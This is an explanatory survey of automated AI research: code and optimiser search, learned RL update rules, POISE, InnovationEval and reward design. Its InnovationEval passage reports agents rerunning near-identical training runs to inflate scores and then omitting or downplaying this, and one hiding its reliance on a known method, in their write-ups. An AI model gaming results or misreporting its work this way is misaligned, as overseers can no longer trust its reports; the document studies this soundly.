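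Writing the evaluation function can take much longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, although Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it set up most of its mathematical problems within hours. The search software is no longer hard to get. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

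### Autoresearch, a loop with one survivor

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. Its three main files are a data preparation script that never changes, the whole training program, and Karpathy's instructions to the agent. The agent edits the training program, runs it for five minutes, and then checks how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the change if this number falls and otherwise restores the previous version. One GPU can run about 12 experiments an hour, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

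Garry's List shows an early session in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. Most of these changes adjusted settings, such as lowering the learning rate over a longer part of the run. One halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. A smaller batch allows more updates in a five-minute run. A run of several days already has plenty of updates, so the same change might have no effect there, or make the results worse.

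Karpathy then ran the agent for about two days on nanochat, his own small language-model project. Fortune (2026) reported that it tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the improvements were found on a 12-layer model and carried over to a 24-layer one. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. Karpathy had already tuned the code himself, so the baseline was not easy to beat. But the larger model was still very small, so the result doesn't show that the changes would help a frontier model.

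In *Auto-research*, adlrocha points out that some gains from one session failed to replicate in the next. The agent also reuses the same validation data for hundreds of experiments, which favours lucky results, as in Si and colleagues' search. If none of 700 changes had any effect and the scores differed only by chance, about six would still beat every score before them. Luck may therefore explain some of the 20 changes, though it is less likely to explain an 11% gain on a model that the search had not used.

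### Why a 52-fold speed-up doesn't make research 52 times faster

The largest reported speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic gives to each new model, described in *When AI builds itself*. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52x. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

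Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Production code usually has much less room for improvement, which is why 23% was a good result for Google's matrix kernel. Comparing models over time is more informative, since they all had the same task. Their results are harder to compare with people's, because Anthropic doesn't give a figure for a researcher who works on the problem for a week.

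Even a true 52-fold speed-up of training would leave the rest of research as slow as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall effect. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 30 spent waiting for training runs and 70 spent choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. Making the runs 52 times faster cuts the waiting to about 35 minutes, but the project still takes more than 70 hours, so it is only 1.4 times faster overall. If waiting had taken 90 of the 100 hours, the same speedup would have made the project 8.5 times faster.

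A team might use the saved time to run more experiments instead of finishing early. That would be valuable, but somebody would have to interpret the additional results. Human review became a similar bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude began writing so much of the code.

### Optimisers and architectures

AutoML-Zero, which a Google team built in 2020, evolved training algorithms without a language model. It started from empty programs and changed them at random, using only basic mathematical operations. On small image-classification tasks, it rediscovered two-layer neural networks and the standard method of training them. Most random edits break a program, so the search had to test enormous numbers of candidates on very small problems.

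In 2023 Google researchers found an optimiser called Lion with a search that started from AdamW instead of an empty program. They tried candidates on small tasks, moved the best to larger ones and then simplified the winner. Lion works with each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. With its standard settings, and leaving aside a term that shrinks the weights, the rule is:

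change in weight = −learning rate × sign(0.9 × running average of past gradients + 0.1 × current gradient)

Suppose the running average for a weight is 0.02 and the current gradient is −0.05. The sum in brackets is 0.018 − 0.005 = 0.013. Because the sum is positive, Lion lowers the weight by exactly the learning rate, and it would do the same if the sum were 13. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. In the developers' tests, Lion also trained some image models with much less compute. But it has not displaced optimisers that people designed. For example, autoresearch started from code that uses Muon and AdamW.

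Researchers have made bolder claims about automated architecture discovery. ASI-Arch, a system built on language-model agents, ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 designs that its developers described as state of the art. In July 2025 they called the result an "AlphaGo moment", after the program that beat a world champion at Go. All the designs used linear attention, a form of attention in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

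There are good reasons to doubt that this was such a breakthrough. The search used models of about 20 million parameters, and the developers tested promising designs at only a few hundred million. The designs were variations on DeltaNet, an architecture that people had invented. With so many attempts, some would have beaten DeltaNet by luck. Part of each design's score also came from a model judge rather than a measurement. The developers presented the growing number of successful designs as a scaling law for discovery, but a running total cannot fall, even if later designs are no better.

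AutoResearch-RL, from 2026, adds reinforcement learning to a loop like Karpathy's, training the model that proposes changes with the validation score as the reward. Its developers claim that after about 300 experiments it matched or beat hand-tuned settings on a nanochat task that fits on one GPU. Karpathy's agent also improved on hand-tuned code without this training, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning helped. When Si and colleagues trained an idea generator on the results of its experiments, the average score of its ideas rose but the best score did not. Neither AutoResearch-RL nor ASI-Arch has shown that an automated search can find an architecture worth using in a frontier model.

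### Changing the weights directly

In a November 2026 blog post, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT described what they call weight-space programming, in which a language model changes another network's weights itself, without running any training code. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that often repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. In an initial test, 85 of Qwen's 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

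Astra could analyse the weights in Python and could run the small model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers produced, then changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, to weaken that pattern. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of mathematics answers cut off by the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

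The edit probably didn't teach the model any mathematics. When Astra edited Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself in this way, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who did not take part, says Astra could probably make such edits only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same.

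*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested the skill on 42 tasks. It limited how often an agent could run the network, so that the agent had to analyse the weights instead of relying on trial and error. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 for writing small networks from scratch and 0.74 for working out what a network does, but only 0.40 for repairs. No agent's repair of a language model came close to one fitted by gradient descent. The Claude models also did no better than guessing at telling impossible edits from difficult ones. These scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic audit flagged for possible cheating count as zero until a person reviews them.

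Direct edits to a model's weights can sometimes match training when there are only a few examples. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) found that edits were as accurate as fine-tuning on the same examples, but did worse when the wording changed.

A preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues goes further by having a model edit its own 27 billion weights. In eight sessions under the main protocol, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Three smaller versions either made no edit or made themselves worse. For now, direct editing looks more useful for fixing a specific fault than for replacing a training run.

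### Trial length, survivors and stopping

Anyone setting up one of these searches has to decide how long each trial should run. With 1,000 GPU-hours, autoresearch could run 12,000 five-minute trials. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours on a single candidate, which would allow only ten. Short trials cover more ideas but favour changes that help early in training, such as the smaller batch. Staged tests are a reasonable compromise. The same 1,000 GPU-hours would cover 6,000 five-minute trials, ten-hour trials of the best 40, and a 100-hour trial of the winner. The short trials still have to predict the long ones to some extent, which is worth checking on a few known changes before the search starts.

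How many versions a search should keep depends on whether each useful change helps on its own. Keeping only the best version, as autoresearch does, suits learning rates and similar settings, where each gain usually adds to the last. It fails when a new design needs several edits before it beats the old one, because the search discards the first edit. Keeping a population of versions can preserve such a design, but it splits the budget among them. With a budget of only 50 trials, it is probably better to keep one version and occasionally start afresh.

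The rule for accepting a change should also allow for noise. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a loop in which a small model edits its own weights and tests each edit on two batches of questions. The loop keeps an edit only if the model solves enough additional questions overall and does no worse on either batch. After each round, the researchers also score the model on validation questions but never give it the result. For training code, a simple equivalent is to repeat each promising run with different random seeds, then test the accepted changes together on data the search has never used.

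If scores on that unseen data stop rising while the search's own scores continue to improve, the search is probably overfitting to its test and should stop. It should also stop when the likely saving no longer covers the cost of more searching. Cutting 1% from the $2.75 million Olmo 3 run would save $27,500, which would not pay for much searching. On a $100 million run, the same cut would save $1 million, and a laboratory that reuses the code saves again on every later run.

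## Discovering new update rules for reinforcement learning

The update rule determines how much more or less likely a model becomes to repeat each part of an attempt. It is usually only a few dozen lines of code, but it is harder to improve automatically than a kernel. The only real test is a training run, and a rule that looks sensible can make training collapse halfway through.

Researchers have automated the design of update rules in two ways. Some train a neural network to act as the rule. Others ask a language model to write the rule as code, then test each version by training an agent with it.

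### What a hand-designed rule looks like

GRPO is the rule that several of these searches start from. It changes the model's weights so as to increase this quantity:

objective = mean over answers of [ mean over tokens of ( min(r × A, clip(r) × A) − β × D ) ]

- A is the answer's group-relative advantage. Every token in an answer gets the same A.
- r is a token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote the answer. It starts at 1 and moves away from 1 as the weights change.
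- clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a ratio of 1.3 becomes 1.2 and a ratio of 0.7 becomes 0.8.
- D estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of a fixed reference model. β sets how heavily the rule penalises that drift.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, and the answer has an advantage of +1. Raising the probability to 0.12 gives a ratio of 1.2. Raising it further no longer increases the clipped part of the objective, so one lucky answer cannot change the model too much. The "min" keeps the clip from blocking corrections when a probability has moved in the wrong direction. With ε = 0.2, and leaving the drift penalty aside, the four possible cases are:

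| A | r | r × A | clip(r) × A | Smaller value | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Probability goes up |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Probability goes down |

Even the averaging is a design choice. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer first, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in a 100-token wrong answer gets. Researchers have since altered most parts of the formula by hand. DAPO, a 2025 variant, allows probabilities to rise further than GRPO does before the clip takes effect.

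### Training a network to be the rule

A network can replace a formula like this if it takes in a record of what happened and outputs instructions for changing the model. Researchers train such a network with meta-gradients. A meta-gradient measures how a small change to the update rule would affect the error of a model trained with that rule, whereas an ordinary gradient measures how a small change to the model's weights would affect its error.

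Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0 and should be 4. Its error is ½(w − 4)², so the gradient at the start is −4. The update rule subtracts η times the gradient, which gives a new weight of 4η. If η is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 and the error is 6.48. The new error also depends on η, and its derivative with respect to η is 4 × (4η − 4), or −14.4 when η is 0.1. The derivative is negative, so a slightly larger η would have reduced the error further. With an η of 0.244, the error after the update would have been 4.57.

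In this example, η is the only adjustable part of the rule. When the rule is a network, the same calculation applies to all its weights, and it usually traces the result back through several updates instead of one. This takes a lot of memory because the computer must keep the intermediate results of every update it traces.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind used this method in 2020 to train a rule they called Learned Policy Gradient. Most reinforcement learning systems include a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and a formula for training it, but Oh and colleagues built in neither. Each learner (a network that plays a game) produced a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and how the rule used them was determined by training. They trained the rule on toy problems such as small grid worlds. It then worked on Atari video games, beating human scores on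 14 of them, but overall it was not as good as the best rules designed by people.

### DiscoRL

Their follow-up, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), used the same basic method with much more computing power and much harder games. The resulting rules are known as DiscoRL.

Each learner takes the screen as input and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible action. It also makes two sets of predictions with no assigned meaning, one about the current situation and one about each action. Oh and colleagues added two conventional predictions, one of how much reward each action will lead to and one of the learner's policy one step later.

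The rule is a separate network, the meta-network. For each step of the game, it receives the learner's policies and predictions for that step and several later ones, along with the rewards and whether the game ended. It outputs a target policy and targets for the two sets of unlabelled predictions. The learner changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The meta-network doesn't take the screen as input, so it can train learners on games that look completely different from the ones used to discover it.

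A population of learners played 57 Atari games while meta-gradients adjusted the meta-network to increase the reward the learners later earned. Oh and colleagues then froze the rule, called it Disco57, and used it to train new learners from scratch. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, the new learners averaged 13.86 across the 57 games after the top and bottom quarters of scores were dropped. This was better than any published rule, including MuZero, a strong DeepMind system that plans ahead.

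The rule had been tuned on those same games, though, so its results on unfamiliar ones are better evidence. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games whose levels change every time, Disco57 beat the published results of both MuZero and PPO. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, it would have come third among more than 40 teams in a 2021 competition. A second version, Disco103, was also trained on ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on several benchmarks that neither version had trained on, which suggests that a wider range of training environments produces a more general rule.

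Finding Disco57 took 1,024 TPU cores (Google's AI chips) about 64 hours. The learners trained for roughly 600 million steps per game, about as much play as three ordinary experiments on the full Atari set. Few university groups have access to that much computing power, but it is not much for a search that replaces years of manual trial and error.

People still designed much of the system. They chose the form of the learner's outputs, added the two conventional predictions, decided how to measure the distance from the targets, and picked the games. They also used a standard hand-designed method to estimate the meta-gradients. The system itself discovered how to turn experience into targets. Oh and colleagues examined the rule and found that it had learned to bootstrap, which means using predictions about later moments to set targets for earlier ones. People had worked out this technique decades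 earlier, but nobody had built it into the part of the rule that the system learned.

The rule is also hard to inspect because it consists of network weights rather than a formula that an engineer can read and edit. Oh and colleagues tested it on games, and its results there provide little evidence about whether a similar rule could train a language model. Discovering such a rule with meta-gradients would take a great deal of computation, since the calculation would have to run through repeated updates of a model with billions of weights.

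### Having a language model write the rule

A rule written as code is easier to read, and testing it needs only an ordinary training run. DiscoPOP, from Sakana AI and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge in 2024, was an early demonstration. It dealt with preference tuning. GPT-4 wrote a loss function, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, and GPT-4 then saw the resulting score before writing another. After about 100 attempts, the team singled out this function:

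loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + s × e^(−x)

Here x measures how much more strongly the model favours the better answer in a pair than a reference model does, and s rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from clearly negative to clearly positive, so the function switches from one standard loss to another. It also has a bump in the middle. With the team's settings, the loss rises from 0.79 at x = −0.1 to 0.87 at x = 0.1, so training in that range pushes the model away from the better answer. A person would probably have rejected the function on sight, but it matched or beat standard ones on several tasks that the search had not used.

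Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning with a system called POISE. They tested 63 variants of GRPO. Gemini 3 Pro did all the reasoning and coding. Each variant trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on the same 5,000 problems with the same settings.

In each cycle, POISE picks an earlier rule to build on, generates several proposals for improving it, and chooses one after checking them for logic, feasibility and novelty. It then writes the code, checks that the code matches the proposal, and runs the training. Finally, it writes an explanation of the result and archives it with the code and scores so that later proposals can draw on them.

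The score, called Overall, is a weighted average of six mathematics benchmarks. Two of them, the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), count slightly more than the rest. This is how POISE arrived at its best rule:

| Rule | Main change | AIME 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 26.7 | 47.8 |
| RF-GRPO | Limits very large advantages and adds partial rewards for correct format | 33.3 | 48.1 |
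| BN-GRPO | Divides by the spread of rewards across the batch, not the group | 26.7 | 44.2 |
| AV-GRPO | Divides by an "analytic" measure of the group's spread | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| VM-AV-GRPO | Calculates averages from validly formatted answers only | 43.3 | 52.5 |

### How POISE reached its best rule

VM-AV-GRPO began with a problem that POISE identified in AV-GRPO. Answers in an invalid format lowered the group's average score, so a wrong answer in a valid format could score above the average, and training would reinforce it.

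Suppose a group of eight has one correct answer, four valid but wrong ones and three invalid ones, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. (These numbers are invented.) The mean is −0.25, so the four wrong answers all get positive advantages. POISE's solution was to calculate the mean and the spread from the valid answers alone:

mean = (sum of valid rewards + α) ÷ (number of valid answers + α + β)

spread = √(mean × (1 − mean))

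advantage of a valid answer = (reward − mean) ÷ spread

In this formula, α and β are small constants that keep the estimate from being too extreme when there are few valid answers. (This β has nothing to do with the one in GRPO.) The rule also sets a minimum for the spread and gives every invalid answer a fixed penalty. If α and β are both 1 and the penalty is −2, the advantages in the example become:

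| Kind of answer | Number | GRPO's formula | VM-AV-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.89 | +1.58 |
| Valid but wrong | 4 | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| Invalid | 3 | −1.13 | −2.00 |

The rule then adjusts the penalty for each valid but wrong answer according to its length. An answer half the average length gets double the penalty, and one twice the average length gets half, which discourages the model from giving up early with a guess.

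The constants also let the model learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, which it can't do under GRPO. With the same settings as above, eight valid but wrong answers have an estimated mean of 0.1 and a spread of 0.3, so each gets an advantage of −0.33. FA-GRPO, an earlier POISE variant, used fixed penalties for such groups and scored 49.9. According to POISE's analysis of that variant, a model that is penalized equally for all wrong answers learns what to avoid but not what to do instead.

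The explanation for the previous step, AV-GRPO, is less convincing. Its "analytic" spread, √(mean of squared rewards − square of mean reward), is another way to write the standard deviation that GRPO already uses. Xia and colleagues describe this spread as the breakthrough, saying it strengthens the signal from rare successes. But if one answer in eight is correct, both formulas give a spread of 0.33 and an advantage of +2.65 for the correct answer.

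The change did make a difference compared with BN-GRPO, the rule AV-GRPO was built on. Suppose a batch contains that group and one in which four of eight answers are right. The spread across the batch is 0.42, so BN-GRPO gives the rare correct answer an advantage of only +2.06. AV-GRPO restores the larger advantage. Its 3.1-point gain over the original GRPO must have come from something else, such as its stricter format penalty, its weaker encouragement of random exploration, its minimum spread, or luck. Xia and colleagues say that the gain reflects several changes made together and that their explanations are hypotheses.

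### How much of POISE's gain is real?

About 3.3 points of the 4.6-point gain come from AIME 2025, a 30-problem exam on which the number of problems solved rose from 8 to 13. A problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right, so a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would solve it in 48% of tests. The same model could therefore easily gain or lose a few problems when tested again.

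None of the benchmark questions were in the training set, but POISE used the benchmark scores to decide which rules to build on. Xia and colleagues report the winner's score on the same benchmarks, with one score per rule and no repeat runs. As in the searches over training code, picking the highest score favours rules that got lucky. About two dozen variants beat GRPO, while the worst scored 14.1. Retraining GRPO and VM-AV-GRPO five times each and testing them on new problems would show whether the gain is real. This would take ten training runs, far fewer than the search used.

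POISE also kept some low-scoring rules as starting points, which seems to have helped. In 11 of 21 comparable rounds, the best descendant came from a rule that was not the highest scorer when POISE selected it. BN-GRPO scored only 44.2, but the eventual winner descended from it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping more than one rule, though noise could explain part of the pattern, since some rules score low in a single run through bad luck.

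A separate search aimed specifically to shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy. Six of the ten new rules produced shorter answers, and four of those also beat GRPO's Overall score. The best, DACE-GRPO, scored 51.7 and cut the average length from 474 words to 336. It rewards brevity only in correct answers, and more strongly on questions that the model usually gets right. Another rule also rewarded brevity only in correct answers, but its score fell to 27.8 and its answers became a third longer.

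### Banning the familiar methods

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) searched for complete update rules and banned three standard techniques to push the language model towards something new. The rules could not bootstrap, use temporal-difference errors (the gaps between successive predictions of future reward), or pair a policy with a separate network that judges its actions. GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code by rewriting one component of an existing rule or combining two rules. To avoid combining near-copies, the search favoured pairs whose code differed.

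Sygkounas and colleagues tested each rule by using it to train agents on five classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They repeated each task with five random seeds, so every rule needed 25 training runs. This repetition was feasible because the tasks take far less compute than training a language model. Even so, each generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a search of ten generations took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

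On a scale where 1 is roughly the best expected performance, the top rules from GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69 and those from Claude scored 0.37 to 0.47. Each model was used in only two searches, but the scores are far apart, so the choice of model probably matters a lot. After the search, a language model suggested a range for each number in the best rules, and a program tried random values within those ranges. Sygkounas and colleagues report that the tuned rules were competitive with established algorithms, including PPO.

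The scores somewhat overstate performance because they use the best moment of each training run. A rule would still score well if the agent it trained learned to land the spacecraft and then forgot how. The ban means the search tests originality more than usefulness. DiscoRL arrived at bootstrapping without instructions, which suggests that the technique is popular because it works, and a laboratory that wants the best rule has no reason to forbid it.

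### InnovationEval and the rule the agents had to match

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is the hardest test so far of whether AI can invent a training method. It compares an agent's invention with one from a human paper that the agent has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results, for which the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), published in January 2026.

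SDPO addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a model writes a program that crashes because of one wrong index. GRPO lowers the probability of the whole program, including all the correct lines. SDPO shows the model the error message and has it recalculate the probability of each token in its original program. With the error in view, the probability of the wrong index might fall from 0.6 to 0.1, while most other tokens barely change. Training then moves the model's original predictions towards the better-informed ones:

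loss = mean over tokens of the distance between P(next token | question, answer so far) and P(next token | question, feedback, answer so far)

The model thus acts as its own teacher, using feedback it didn't have when it first answered. If a task provides only a right-or-wrong score, a correct answer from the same group can serve as the feedback.

Owen and Bye asked two AI models working as agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

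Neither came close to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to be copied from older methods. Comparing scores after similar training time and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents had inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Their transcripts show that they knew this would raise their scores artificially. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did very little, and hardly acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn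 on. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate, but they had to check every claim themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

### Knowing the answer was not enough

Newer models released before Epoch AI finished its report had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they also failed to match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, although Astra had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still fell short of the original result.

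These failures suggest that a lack of ideas was only part of the problem. As in Si and colleagues' experiments, a run can fail because of bad code as well as a bad idea. An agent with a limited budget has to guess which it is, and Fable 5.1 apparently guessed wrong.

### Why POISE found gains and InnovationEval found so little

The two projects gave AI very different jobs. Xia and colleagues gave POISE a working training system with fixed settings and scoring, and let it change only the update rule. InnovationEval left nearly everything to the agent. POISE also started from plain GRPO, which has well-known weaknesses that people had already spent two years fixing. The agents in InnovationEval had to improve on a strong baseline that already included the easy gains.

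The standards for success also differed greatly. POISE succeeded if any of its 63 variants scored higher than GRPO, and it did not have to separate real gains from lucky runs. Owen and Bye rejected lucky gains that agents got by rerunning experiments. POISE's search was not cheating, because it was done openly and its variants differed from each other, but luck could have helped it in much the same way. AV-GRPO's main formula turned out to be the same as GRPO's, so Owen and Bye would presumably not have accepted it as an invention.

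However, InnovationEval is a very hard test. Most ideas in the field fail, and Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Most human researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not have matched it either. A fairer comparison would give people the same baseline, budget and deadline. InnovationEval also covers only one invention so far, and the agents might do better on a different one.

The evidence best supports automating a narrow version of this work, in which people provide the training system and the test, and a language model proposes and codes changes to the update rule. The baseline should be the best rule already available, with its settings tuned as carefully as the new rule's. Each candidate should get the same training time, since Sol's method looked more than twice as good before Owen and Bye adjusted for its slowness and reruns. A program outside the agent's control should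 log every run, including failures. Checking the winning formula by hand is also worthwhile, since ten minutes of this would have been enough to spot that AV-GRPO's new measure of spread was the same as the old one.

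## Writing rewards and grading answers

POISE could compare 63 update rules because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Much of what people want from a model, such as sound medical advice, has no answer key, so somebody has to find another way to score it. There are four common kinds of reward, and it usually makes sense to consider them in this order:

| Reward | Cost | Human work it replaces | Where it fails |
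|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check, such as an answer key or unit tests | Almost nothing per answer, once the key or tests exist | Marking answers | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, or accepts programs that pass incomplete tests |
| Reward program written by a model | Cheap to run, but testing each draft takes a training run | Writing and tuning reward code | Depends on a measure of success that a person supplies |
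| Model judge with a rubric | A model call for every answer | Grading open-ended answers | Accepts answers that only look right, and the rubric leaves things out |
| Reward model trained on AI preferences | Many comparisons at the start, then cheap to run | Choosing the better of two answers | Less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data |

### Fixed checks and their mistakes

A mathematics checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. Most of its mistakes are false negatives, where it rejects a correct answer. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of a difference in language, format or notation.

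Unit tests tend to produce false positives because they cover only part of what a program should do, so some wrong programs pass. Using a model to write better tests can be unreliable. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests written by models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

A model also learns nothing from a pass-or-fail check until it occasionally passes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded them only for producing all of it. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned the task after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Partial credit can solve this problem, but someone has to work out what counts as getting closer.

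### Eureka: a model writes the reward program

Robotics researchers have long had to write rewards that give partial credit. A robot hand that earns a reward only for spinning a pen would almost never earn one, so they also reward smaller achievements, such as keeping the fingertips near the pen. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed this work to GPT-4:

1. A person supplies a description of the task, the simulator's code and a fitness function, which measures success at the task itself.
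2. GPT-4 reads the description and the code, then writes 16 reward programs.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a separate controller for the robot with each program that runs.
4. The fitness function scores the controllers. GPT-4 gets back the best reward program, along with statistics showing how each part of the reward and the fitness score changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of that program, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

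The training statistics help GPT-4 identify which part of a reward to change. For instance, if a penalty stays flat throughout training, the controller is probably not learning from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

In one example, the first reward for turning an object added the distance between the fingertips and the object, which rewards the hand for moving away. The revised reward used e^(−10 × distance) instead, which equals 1 at zero distance and falls to 0.37 at a distance of 0.1.

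Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. The experts had an advantage because people had tuned the training settings for the original rewards. But Eureka ran its search five times per task, so it could try up to 400 reward programs against the same fitness function used for the comparison.

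### Rewards that succeed in the wrong way

A fitness function can miss a flaw that a person would notice immediately. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, asked for a reward that would make a simulated humanoid walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package, which counted as success because it reached the target.

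The RDA system adds a model that watches videos of the robot and describes what went wrong. In one case, RDA detected that the robot was leaning on the package with its torso, then rewrote the reward so that moving the package forward counted only while both hands were touching it.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA's rewards scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's and 0.25 for rewards written by people. The task completion rate was 42% with RDA, slightly higher with Eureka, and 8% with the human-written rewards. The instruction scores may be too high for RDA, because GPT-4.1 assigned them based on videos, and RDA had used GPT-5 in much the same way to improve its rewards.

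These searches take a lot of computing because each candidate needs its own training run. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that Eureka wastes some of this computing because it often writes the same reward twice with different variable names, much as Claude repeated research ideas. Newer models may need fewer attempts, but this is hard to judge from recent work. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reran Eureka's loop with GPT-6 Astra and only four candidates, but it used four to match the other methods' training budgets.

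The same search would take far more compute for a language model, since every draft of the reward would need a post-training run. For open-ended answers, laboratories can instead use a model to grade.

### From AI feedback to rubrics

AI grading began as a replacement for people who compared answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and the scores determine the predicted choice:

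probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. When someone chooses B, training moves the two scores closer together.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels for harmful behaviour with a model's judgments, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. People wrote a short list of principles. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to those principles, and Anthropic used supervised fine-tuning to train it on the revised versions. The model then compared pairs of answers using the principles, and Anthropic used its choices to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. This second stage became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The method saved time when Anthropic changed the principles, because it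 didn't need to collect new human labels for harm.

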